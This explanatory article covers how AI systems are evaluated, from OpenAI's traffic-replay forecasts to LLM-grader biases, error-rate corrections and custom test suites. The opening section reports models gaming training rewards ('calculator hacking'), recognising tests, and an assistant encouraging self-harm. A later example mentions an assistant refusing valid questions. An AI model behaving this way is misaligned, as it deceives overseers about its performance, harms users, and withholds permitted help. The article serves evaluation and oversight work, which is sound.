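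Williams and colleagues tested the simulation on four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. Models classified conversations as tests about as often in the simulation as in live traffic, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. The simulation also predicted misbehaviour better than OpenAI's older method, which used a collection of prompts that had caused problems before. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the older method.

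However, a much simpler forecast for GPT-5.4, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did surprisingly well. The simulation was more accurate for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a preregistered statistical test found no overall improvement. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate really changed, which are the ones developers most need to know about before a release.

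The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming training rewards that first appeared in GPT-5.1. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, particularly in how tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

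Replaying realistic traffic can't replace testing with deliberately dangerous prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that replayed conversations show only risks above a certain frequency, while targeted tests can look for extremely rare ones. Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 3 in 100,000. The assistant in the earlier example encouraged self-harm once in 50,000 replies, or 2 in 100,000, which is below that threshold. The study also left out business customers, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, where misbehaviour may look different. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI describes using static tests, monitoring and adversarial audits side by side.

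### Governance is a property of an organisation

Two banks can use the same model to assess loan applications, but only one might keep records of every decision, name a manager who can switch the system off, and let rejected applicants appeal to a person. Testing the model cannot reveal this difference, because accountability, documentation and oversight are properties of the organisation. Governance standards are therefore used to audit the organisation's processes.

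The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, but it doesn't set an accuracy score that a system has to reach. The organisation must decide what to monitor and how, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly recommends that organisations choose suitable metrics, document them and keep checking whether they still work, but it explicitly leaves them to decide how much risk to accept. In the survey behind the AI Index, 36% of organisations named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their practices in 2025, and 33% named NIST's framework.

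Some governance processes can be counted, but an organization can easily meet the counts without governing well. A bank could report that a person reviews 100% of the model's rejections, even if each review lasts four seconds. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what AI developers disclose about things like their training data, has a related weakness. The fall in its average score from 58 to 40 in 2025 is useful information, but a developer can gain points by honestly describing poor oversight.

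There is also little evidence that better processes lead to better results. In the AI Index survey, the share of businesses without any responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the share of organisations that rated their response to AI incidents as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. Counting policies would therefore have given a more positive picture than asking about incidents. The new policies may have made companies more honest about their weaknesses, or the incidents may have become harder to handle.

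The European Union's AI Act makes some of these processes legal duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI tools for recruitment, education and credit. Article 15 requires such a system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and its provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy figure, and the provider has to justify the level it chooses, because a level appropriate for sorting job applications may be far too low for deciding who gets a loan. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

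These duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies access to technical standards before the rules apply. Those standards are supposed to turn the legal requirements into concrete steps, so the delay is partly due to the missing metrics.

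The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the amendment also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. Lawmakers could impose that ban without waiting for a technical standard because it doesn't depend on how accurate a system is.

### Medicine has a detailed benchmark but no pass mark

Experts can recognise good work in their field, and medicine has gone furthest in turning that knowledge into a test. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, grades replies in 5,000 conversations about health against criteria written with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The conversations cover seven themes, such as emergencies, and the criteria cover five aspects of a reply, such as accuracy and completeness.

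Each conversation has its own rubric. The physicians gave every criterion points, positive for things a reply should do and negative for things it shouldn't. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

Suppose a parent writes that a toddler has swallowed a button battery, which can burn through the throat within hours. An invented rubric might give 10 points for sending the family to an emergency department at once, 5 for asking when it happened and 3 for plain language, and subtract 8 for advising them to make the child vomit. A reply that gives the emergency advice in plain language earns 13 of 18 points, or 72%. A friendly reply in plain language that asks when it happened but never mentions the emergency department earns 8 points, or 44%. The second reply could lead to the child's death, but in an average over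 thousands of replies, its score counts the same as a mediocre answer's.

HealthBench therefore also scores the worst of several replies to the same conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but that scores fell by a third in the worst case. The models were still unreliable at responding to emergencies and asking for missing information. A patient usually gets one reply and can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones, so the worst-case score is probably closer to what a hospital needs to know.

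Other medical tests measure different things. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 of HealthBench's most difficult conversations, which makes it better at separating strong models but less typical of what patients ask. Stanford's MedHELM divides medical work into 121 tasks, including note-writing and paperwork that a test of conversations mostly leaves out. A hospital choosing software for discharge letters could reasonably prefer MedHELM, while the maker of a health chatbot could reasonably prefer HealthBench. None of these benchmarks sets a score at which a model is fit to advise patients.

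### What happened when clinicians and patients used the models

Two studies of GPT-4o suggest that no such score could be valid for every use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Kenya. Some clinicians had a GPT-4o-based tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. GPT-4o had scored only 32% on HealthBench, so a pass mark of 50% would have ruled out a model that turned out to be useful in this role.

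Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes, so the study doesn't prove that the tool made patients healthier. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also took part in the research. The tool's effect depended partly on how clinicians used it. They at first left many of the most serious warnings unresolved, and they did better after Penda coached them.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used GPT-4o or one of two other models, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

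Part of the problem was that participants left out details the model needed. In Nairobi, a trained clinician had already examined the patient and written notes, so GPT-4o had better information and a professional to judge its advice. The two uses have very different system gaps, as defined in the first section, and a single HealthBench score can't reflect both. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing details, so the 34.5% shouldn't be applied to them. Finding out requires testing them with real users, because Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how people would do.

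### Law and insurance

Many medical decisions get fairly quick feedback. For example, a doctor can see whether a rash clears up, and a scan can confirm a diagnosis. In some other fields, results arrive too late to guide the choice of a model.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to estimate what injury claims will cost, and the average claim takes three years to settle. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. If the insurer started with Fable 5.1, it will probably have replaced the model several times before it knows how good those estimates were. It will never discover some errors. If the model wrongly recommends refusing a claim and the customer gives up, the insurer's records will show a correct refusal. An accuracy figure based on disputed claims would miss every such error.

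Lawyers face similar delays, because a badly drafted clause may do no harm until somebody sues over it. They also disagree about the right answer. Legal benchmarks such as LegalBench, a collection of 162 tasks that legal professionals helped to write, work best where a question has a settled answer. Suppose seven of every ten lawyers would call a particular clause enforceable. If every question in a benchmark divided lawyers this way and one randomly chosen lawyer supplied the answers, a model that always gave the majority view would score about 70%. A model could score much higher only by learning that one lawyer's opinions.

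A panel of lawyers would make the answer key more stable but hide their disagreement, which is often what a client most needs to hear about. A law firm may reasonably want a model that warns of a 30% chance of losing, but that warning earns no credit on a benchmark with one right answer per question. The hiring tasks in AlphaEval, where agents scored far lower than in technology research, may have had the same problem, because two good recruiters can choose different people from the same CVs.

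## How model-based graders work and how their errors are corrected

A company has to grade its system's output even where good lawyers or recruiters disagree, and it can rarely pay experts to read everything. Drawing on earlier studies, Commey (2026) roughly estimates in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that grading 1,000 outputs costs $1,000 or more with people and $10 to $50 with a language model. This difference explains the appeal of a model-based grader, a language model instructed to score or compare outputs. Researchers often call it an LLM judge.

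### What a grader receives and returns

Suppose the shop from the first section wants to know whether its assistant deals with everything a customer raises. For each conversation, the shop's software fills in a template and sends it to the grader. A shortened, invented prompt might read:

> You are checking replies from a shop's support assistant. A customer wrote that a second bottle had leaked, asked for a refund and mentioned having moved. The assistant replied, "I've refunded $24 to your card. Sorry about the leak!" The reply passes if it deals with every point the customer raised. Explain your reasoning in one sentence, then write PASS or FAIL.

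The grader might return:

> The reply covers the refund but doesn't mention the customer's new address. FAIL

A real prompt would contain the whole conversation, and perhaps the shop's policy, a log of the assistant's actions or a reference answer.

The grader produces ordinary text, so another program has to find the verdict and record it as a 1 or a 0. The average of these scores is the observed pass rate. The program can't always find a verdict. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked feedback on students' Python programs, and 9.7% of the verdicts were missing at first, mostly because of formatting problems. In a debate experiment from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a grader's opening verdict. The researchers hadn't saved the raw text, so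 they couldn't tell how many of the recorded votes for A were real.

A newer kind of grader, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of generating text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found such models 37 times cheaper than language models from 2026, but also more biased. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

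### Scoring one reply, comparing two, or using a rubric

The prompt above judges one reply on one criterion. The shop could instead ask for an overall score from 1 to 5. That works on live traffic, where each request has only one reply, but it's hard to say what separates a 3 from a 4. Scores can also shift for irrelevant reasons. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) mentions effects from the score labels, the reference answer and the order of the rubric.

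In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Commey notes that people agree with each other more often on comparisons than on absolute scores, because choosing is easier. Comparisons work well for deciding between two prompts or two models, but they don't measure how good either one is. A new version could win 70% of comparisons while both versions mishandle most refunds. To use comparisons on live traffic, the shop would also have to generate a second reply to each request.

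A rubric splits one broad judgement into several narrow ones, as HealthBench does for medical replies. For the leaking bottle, the grader might check separately whether the reply offered the correct refund and whether it asked about the address. If the pass rate on the second item drops, the developers know what to fix. But a rubric can't penalise a fault that nobody listed, and its wording has to suit the grader as well as the task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that HealthBench's makers refined their criteria for their grader.

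### When a rule or a unit test is better

A language model is a poor grader for anything that software can check exactly. For example, the payment record shows whether a refund went through and stayed under $100, while a grader that reads only the conversation has to rely on what the assistant said. Commey recommends fixed checks for structured output, such as code or data files, and people or model-based graders for open-ended prose. Fixed checks cost almost nothing to run, and a developer can read one to see why a case failed.

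A rule still has to express what its author meant. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine developers built checks for a system that extracted well-known names from tweets. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output. One wanted the system to ignore hashtags, so "#Nike" should produce nothing, while another would accept "Nike" without the # symbol. Both ended up with the same code, which searched the output for the symbol and so matched only the second developer's intention. A rule that compared the output with the tweet could have matched the first developer's intention, but only once that developer had spelled it out.

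### Position, length and self-preference

Much of the research on grader errors goes back to the 2023 study that introduced the MT-Bench benchmark. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, that study found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences about as often as people agreed with each other, but that graders tended to favour answers because of their position or length, or because the grader had written them. Those models are now obsolete, and more recent measurements suggest that the three biases haven't all changed in the same way.

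Position bias has become much less of a problem in the best models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on pairs of answers presented in both orders. An unbiased grader would choose the first answer 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from that rate by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reported that five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, hardly ever changed their verdicts when the order was reversed. Order can still affect verdicts on harder pairs. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, Yang and colleagues found that swapping the answers reversed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts.

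Repeating a test in the same order won't reveal this bias. When Norman and colleagues reran Gemini 2.5 Flash, it gave nearly the same consistently skewed verdicts each time. Evaluators usually guard against the bias by asking the grader to compare the answers in both orders and counting a win only when the two verdicts agree, which doubles the number of grader calls.

The evidence on whether graders are biased towards longer answers is contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the grader's choice (below 0.011 for all 21 graders) and concluded that the bias is now small. But longer answers often contain more useful information, so even a fair grader should favour them somewhat. A correlation this close to zero may mean the measure isn't capturing the effect of length.

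*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padding more directly, using pairs of answers in which the longer one mostly added filler. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the padded answers, scoring +0.44 and +0.40 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones, at −0.12. When the shorter answer lacked real content, all five graders in the study chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so even those that rewarded filler could recognise useful content. Graders may also rely on length when judging style. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), graders' ratings of how wordy a text was correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

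Self-preference is harder to measure because a strong model's own answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that address this by using tasks whose answers can be checked independently. It also reports that *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found graders favouring models from their own family even when using a rubric. A shop that uses one model to answer customers and grade the answers should therefore try a grader from another developer on the same cases.

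### Bad replies that graders accept

For a company monitoring its own product, leniency is often a bigger problem than any of these preferences. The 14 graders that Jain and colleagues tested usually approved more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. Newer models may be less lenient, and the study covers only one kind of task.

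Omissions are especially easy to miss because the grader has to detect something that isn't there. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting errors in correct answers and having seven graders choose between the original and flawed versions. Some flawed answers contained an invented fact, reversed logic or an exaggerated claim, while others left out an important qualification. The paper also tested whether correct verdicts stayed the same when style, length or order changed, and whether the grader's explanation supported its verdict. It measured accuracy separately for each of these eight conditions.

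Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best grader overall on 245 hard items, scoring 89.7% and leading on five of the eight conditions. But it scored 59.2% on omissions, compared with 70.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers had selected these items because at least one of the seven graders got them wrong, which could distort the comparison, so they built a second hard set without looking at the graders' mistakes. Sonnet 4.5 led overall again, with 76.3%, but scored only 36.7% on omissions, this time slightly ahead of Haiku 4.5 at 33.3%. Llama 3.3 70B (56.7%) and GPT-4o-mini (51.7%) scored highest on omissions, although both were among the three weakest graders overall.

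Li and colleagues conclude that a grader's overall accuracy doesn't predict how well it notices omissions. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the weaker models are good at noticing them. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, and GPT-4o-mini got only 51.1% on the whole set, so its omission score may be luck. With only 30 omission items, Llama's score is also compatible with guessing. It is safer to conclude that none of the seven models could reliably spot subtle omissions. All seven are older models, and most of them exceeded 90% on most conditions in the full, easier set.

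A shop should therefore choose a grader by testing it on the failures that matter most to them. The best overall grader can also depend on the material. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Sonnet 4.5 on JudgeBench, which has more reasoning, mathematics and programming.

### Languages other than English

A grader that works in English may be much less reliable in another language. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested this by damaging good reference answers, for example by removing sentences or changing numbers, and asking a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model which version was better. The model chose correctly 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi and 66.0% in Swahili. When it saw each Swahili pair in both orders, it gave the same verdict on only 48% of items. The test used ten reference answers per language and one small model, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap is for leading models.

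Many researchers don't measure how much a grader's agreement with people varies between languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that report one combined figure for several languages, or that rely on agreement measured only in English. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the grader and the way it is prompted in each language before deployment.

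### Why more graders may not help

Voting among several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that five votes from the same small model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger, more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

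In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote among 14 lenient graders caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four graders objected to raised this to 30.9%.

### Calibrating a grader against people

Calibration means checking how a grader's verdicts compare with human ones. People label a sample of outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the evaluator then counts where the two agree. Suppose the shop does this with 200 conversations chosen at random:

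| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| People fail | 24 | 36 | 60 |

The grader agrees with people on 169 of 200 conversations, or 84.5%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both pass most conversations. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

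If the grader and the people each kept their overall pass rates but picked at random which conversations to pass, they would agree 61.4% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.845 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Norman and colleagues found a much larger difference between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Part of that difference probably comes from pairs that people called ties, which the researchers excluded from raw agreement but apparently not from kappa. With only two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70.

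Kappa helps to compare graders, but the shop learns more from the grader's true and false positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, here 133 of 140, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it passes, here 24 of 60, or 40%, which could not be seen from the 84.5% agreement rate alone.

Both rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human fixes that their projects had already merged, so expert labels can be inconsistent too. Calibration measures how well a grader reproduces the labellers' judgement, including any mistakes they share.

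### Why people change their criteria

People also revise their standards while they label. In Shankar and colleagues' study, developers graded outputs from the tweet system while software drafted checks for them. Two developers at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One of the two also said twice that they had failed an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

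Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading. The study was small, and each session lasted about an hour, so some of the drift may have been people getting used to the task. The researchers doubt that more time would have ended it, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme after seeing students' common mistakes.

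If the grading criteria change partway through labeling, the early and late labels reflect different standards, and a grader can't match both. One developer suggested that everyone review 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. A team should also relabel its earlier cases whenever it changes a criterion, and recalculate the grader's error rates.

Revising a rule does not always improve it. The developers who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have come to understand the task better, or they may have lowered their standard to what the system could manage. One check is to ask whether they would have accepted the new rule before seeing how often the system broke the old one.

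### Correcting the pass rate

Once the shop knows both error rates, it can correct the grader's pass rate. The outputs that the grader passes are a mixture of good ones and bad ones:

observed rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = false positive rate + true rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

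and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It works only if the grader passes good outputs more often than bad ones. If the grader passes both at the same rate, the observed pass rate doesn't depend on the true quality.

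With the shop's rates of 0.95 and 0.40, a true pass rate of 70% is measured as 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 78.5%. If the true rate falls to 60%, the measured rate is 73%, so the dashboard shows a drop of 5.5 points when the real drop is 10. Putting 73% into the formula gives (0.73 − 0.40) / 0.55, or 60%.

Most of the distortion comes from the false positive rate. A grader that passed 96% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones, roughly like those in Jain and colleagues' study, would make a 10-point drop in quality look like a 2.1-point drop. A grader can also make a system look worse than it is. The shop's grader does this whenever true quality is above about 89%, because the good replies it wrongly fails then outnumber the bad ones it wrongly passes.

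Correcting the rate adds uncertainty, because the shop estimated both error rates from only 200 conversations. By Lee and colleagues' method, the corrected rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points, even if the grader has scored a huge number of other conversations. Using the 200 human labels alone would also give 70%, with a margin of only 6.4 points.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice. On data from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate made directly from the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The formula is most useful when the shop already has human labels from an earlier period and wants to reuse them.

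### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference is usually a better way to use new human labels. It starts with the grader's pass rate on a large set of outputs, then adjusts it by the average difference between human and grader labels on a small random sample of that set.

Suppose the grader passes 78.5% of 20,000 conversations. In the sample of 200, people pass 140 and the grader passes 157, so the grader's pass rate is 8.5 points too high (17 / 200). Subtracting 8.5 points from 78.5% gives an estimated pass rate of 70%.

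The machine labels reduce the effect of luck in the sample. If the 200 conversations happen to include unusually many good ones, both the people and the grader will tend to pass more of them, so much of that luck cancels out in the difference between their pass rates. The margin of error is about 5.3 points. The shop would need about 284 human labels to get the same margin without the grader, so the 20,000 machine labels replace about 84 human ones, and a more accurate grader would replace more.

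### When the error rates are uncertain

A smaller company might have only 50 labelled conversations, 15 of them bad. If the grader passes 6 of those 15, its false positive rate is again 40%, but passing two more would raise it to 53%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation called constrained maximum likelihood. It treats the true pass rate and the grader's two error rates as unknowns. A program searches for the values that make the full set of human and machine labels most probable.

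When there are few human labels, an unrestricted search can settle on implausible error rates. The method therefore restricts each rate to a range that the labels support. By default, this range is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the labels and no strong prior assumptions. For an observed error rate of 6 out of 15, it runs from about 28% to 55%. The range narrows as labels are added.

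The restriction makes the estimate steadier but biases it if the true rate lies outside the range, which should happen for roughly one rate in four. Shen and colleagues analysed a simpler version in which the user fixes both error rates in advance. If those values are wrong, collecting more data does not remove the bias, so an unrestricted search does better with enough data. When failures are rare, the estimate is most sensitive to errors in the assumed rate at which the grader rejects good outputs.

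In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, roughly the same effect as adding 10% more human labels. A second version groups outputs by the grader's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 30%, roughly equivalent to adding 40% more labels. Both versions handle only pass-or-fail verdicts, so a team that scores replies from 1 to 5 would first have to choose a cut-off.

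### When the labels are out of date

All of these corrections depend on human labels, and live traffic can change after people write them. Suppose the shop keeps its 200 labels from last month while true quality falls from 70% to 60%. The grader now accepts 73% of replies. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the old difference of 8.5 points and give 64.5%. This is too high because the grader accepts some bad replies, so it overstates quality by more when there are more of them. The formula based on error rates would still give 60%. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the error rates stay the same.

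That condition fails if the new bad replies are harder to detect than the old ones. Suppose the entire 10-point fall happens because the assistant stopped mentioning that customers must return the faulty bottle, and the grader passes 90% of the replies that omit this. The observed rate then falls only from 78.5% to 78%, and the formula corrects 78% to 69.1%. The shop would conclude that quality had dropped by less than a point. To find the problem, people would have to label recent conversations, including ones the grader had passed.

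## How a custom suite is built and run continuously

Building a custom suite begins with record-keeping, because people can label recent conversations only if the shop has kept them in enough detail to show what went wrong. Suppose the shop's support assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day, and the shop has so far judged it by complaints and staff impressions.

### Recording conversations and removing personal data

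When the assistant wrote that it had refunded $24 for the leaking bottle, the message alone didn't show whether the refund had gone through. The shop needs to store a record of each conversation, called a trace, that includes the help pages the assistant retrieved, the tools it used and what those tools returned. The trace should also include the versions of the model, the prompt and the returns policy, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether a drop in quality began with a new prompt.

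Traces contain names, addresses and payment details. Software should replace these before anyone reads or grades a conversation, because deleting them can remove facts the case depends on. The customer with the leaking bottle had moved, so a reader needs to see that there were two addresses. If each real address always gets its own invented substitute, the reader can still tell them apart. Automatic replacement will still miss some details, such as a remark about a neighbour's illness, so the shop also has to limit who can read the traces.

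*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes similar precautions at Nubank, a financial company. Nubank masks identifiers and sensitive financial fields, audits access to its logs and grants it only for limited periods. When it uses outside models as graders, its contracts forbid the providers from training on its data.

A test case may also stay in the suite longer than the shop is allowed to keep the original conversation. It is safer to store an invented conversation with the same problem instead.

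### Reading a sample by hand

The shop draws 100 conversations at random, and a member of the support team reads each one and notes what went wrong. Thirty of the conversations are bad. In 12 the assistant ignored part of the customer's message, in 8 it misstated the returns policy, in 6 it passed an easy case to staff, and in 4 it announced a refund that the payment system had rejected. The shop uses these four groups as its failure types.

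After helping more than 50 companies, Husain and Shankar (2026) warn in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* against the common temptation to install a ready-made "helpfulness" metric instead of reading the outputs. Girme, Miller and colleagues give the same advice to product teams at Airbnb in *Eval-driven development*. In their fictionalised example of a travel support assistant, 15 of 100 outputs invented policy details, 8 were too wordy, 5 refused valid questions and 3 had a broken data format. A single helpfulness score would have combined these failures, although each needs a different fix.

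The shop can find failures faster by also reading conversations that led to complaints or ended with a transfer to staff. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which support staff review transferred conversations as part of their job. When the assistant hands over a conversation, the employee sees its attempted reply and the help entries it could have used, and marks whether an entry would have solved the problem. But a customer who believes a wrong answer doesn't ask for a person, so this targeted sample misses some failures. The shop should keep it separate from the random sample and calculate the pass rate only from the random one.

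The company T-Tech has documented the same process on a much larger scale. Its model handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications. Many requests are near-copies, differing only in a number or name, so a random sample would waste much of the time people spend reading it. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) grouped requests that shared a template and sampled each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 requests then gets ten times as many places in the sample as one with 100, instead of a hundred times.

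This made the sample more varied but less typical. On a measure where 0 means an identical mix of applications, the sample's distance from live traffic was 0.281, compared with 0.001 for a random sample. Such a sample is good for finding failures, but its average score must be reweighted to estimate live quality.

Three people then sorted 2,500 of the model's responses by their main failure. Failures to follow instructions about format or content made up 37.9%, misclassifications 36.0% and knowledge errors 19.0%. The labellers' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.62, so small differences between the categories mean little. Partly because of these results, T-Tech gave its model extra training in following instructions.

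### Writing cases and rubrics with experts

The support team now turns the failures into stored cases. The case for the leaking bottle might contain:

- **Request:** the customer's original message, with personal details replaced
- **Records:** an invented order for two $24 bottles, the first already refunded, and an old address
- **Software check:** the assistant issues exactly one refund of $24
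- **Model-based check:** the reply asks for the new address

The customer didn't originally say whether they wanted a refund for one bottle or both, but the records make this clear because someone has already refunded the first. Anthropic's guide recommends cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a reference solution that passes every check. It adds that a case is probably broken if a strong model fails it every time over many attempts.

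Experts will sometimes disagree even about a clear case. At Nubank, three analysts labelled each conversation and the majority decided. Girme and colleagues prefer to name one person who has the final say. That gives the graders a more consistent standard, but it also builds that person's mistakes into every grader.

The suite also needs cases where the assistant should *not* do something. If every case about an angry customer rewards a transfer to staff, developers may end up with an assistant that transfers everyone. Anthropic had this problem with web search, and had to test both questions Claude should look up and questions it should answer from memory. Commey suggests pairs of similar requests that need different answers, such as returning a damaged item and returning an item after a change of mind.

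Anthropic considers 20 to 50 cases from real failures enough to start with, because early changes to a product tend to have large effects. The shop starts with 50 cases and reaches 200 within a few months.

### Calibrating the graders

The shop writes one model-based grader for each failure type that software can't check, and compares each grader's verdicts with human labels. In Girme and colleagues' example, a grader that checked for invented policy details agreed with the product manager 78% of the time. It had been marking accurate paraphrases as inventions. A clearer rubric and some worked examples raised agreement to 88%.

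A bad rubric can make a sound system look bad. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency that could suggest fixes but not carry them out. The first rubric compared its answers with what human operators had done, so it penalised the assistant for not acting and produced a "hallucination rate" of 60%. People found the mistake by checking 20 verdicts.

T-Tech's single grader, which compared pairs of answers, agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.62. Tsymboi and colleagues then graded each kind of task differently. For classification and information extraction, about 63% of traffic, the grader compared answers with a reference that people had checked. For summaries and other writing, it received a checklist for each request. Kappa rose to 0.85, though part of this gain may come from comparing an answer with a reference being easier than deciding which of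 two answers is better.

The shop should measure the grader's final agreement with its labels on conversations it didn't use to improve the rubric, or it will overfit the grader to those labels. Nubank kept 30% of its labelled data for this. On one task, its hand-written grader was right 68.9% of the time, worse than the 77.8% it would have scored by always giving the more common verdict. An automatically improved version reached 88.9%. But the final test had only about 27 of the 90 labelled conversations, so the improved grader got 24 right, compared with 21 for always giving the more common verdict.

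### Setting release thresholds

The shop must next decide what results would stop a release. It requires 99% of refunds to be correct, but allows a larger share of replies to be wordy. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach at the delivery company DoorDash, where the required pass rate can be as high as 99.9% for serious problems and is lower for minor ones.

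Strict thresholds require many test cases. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of refunds are correct, the shop would need 299 randomly chosen refund cases with no errors. For 99.9%, it would need 2,995 such cases and a grader accurate enough that its mistakes didn't obscure the result.

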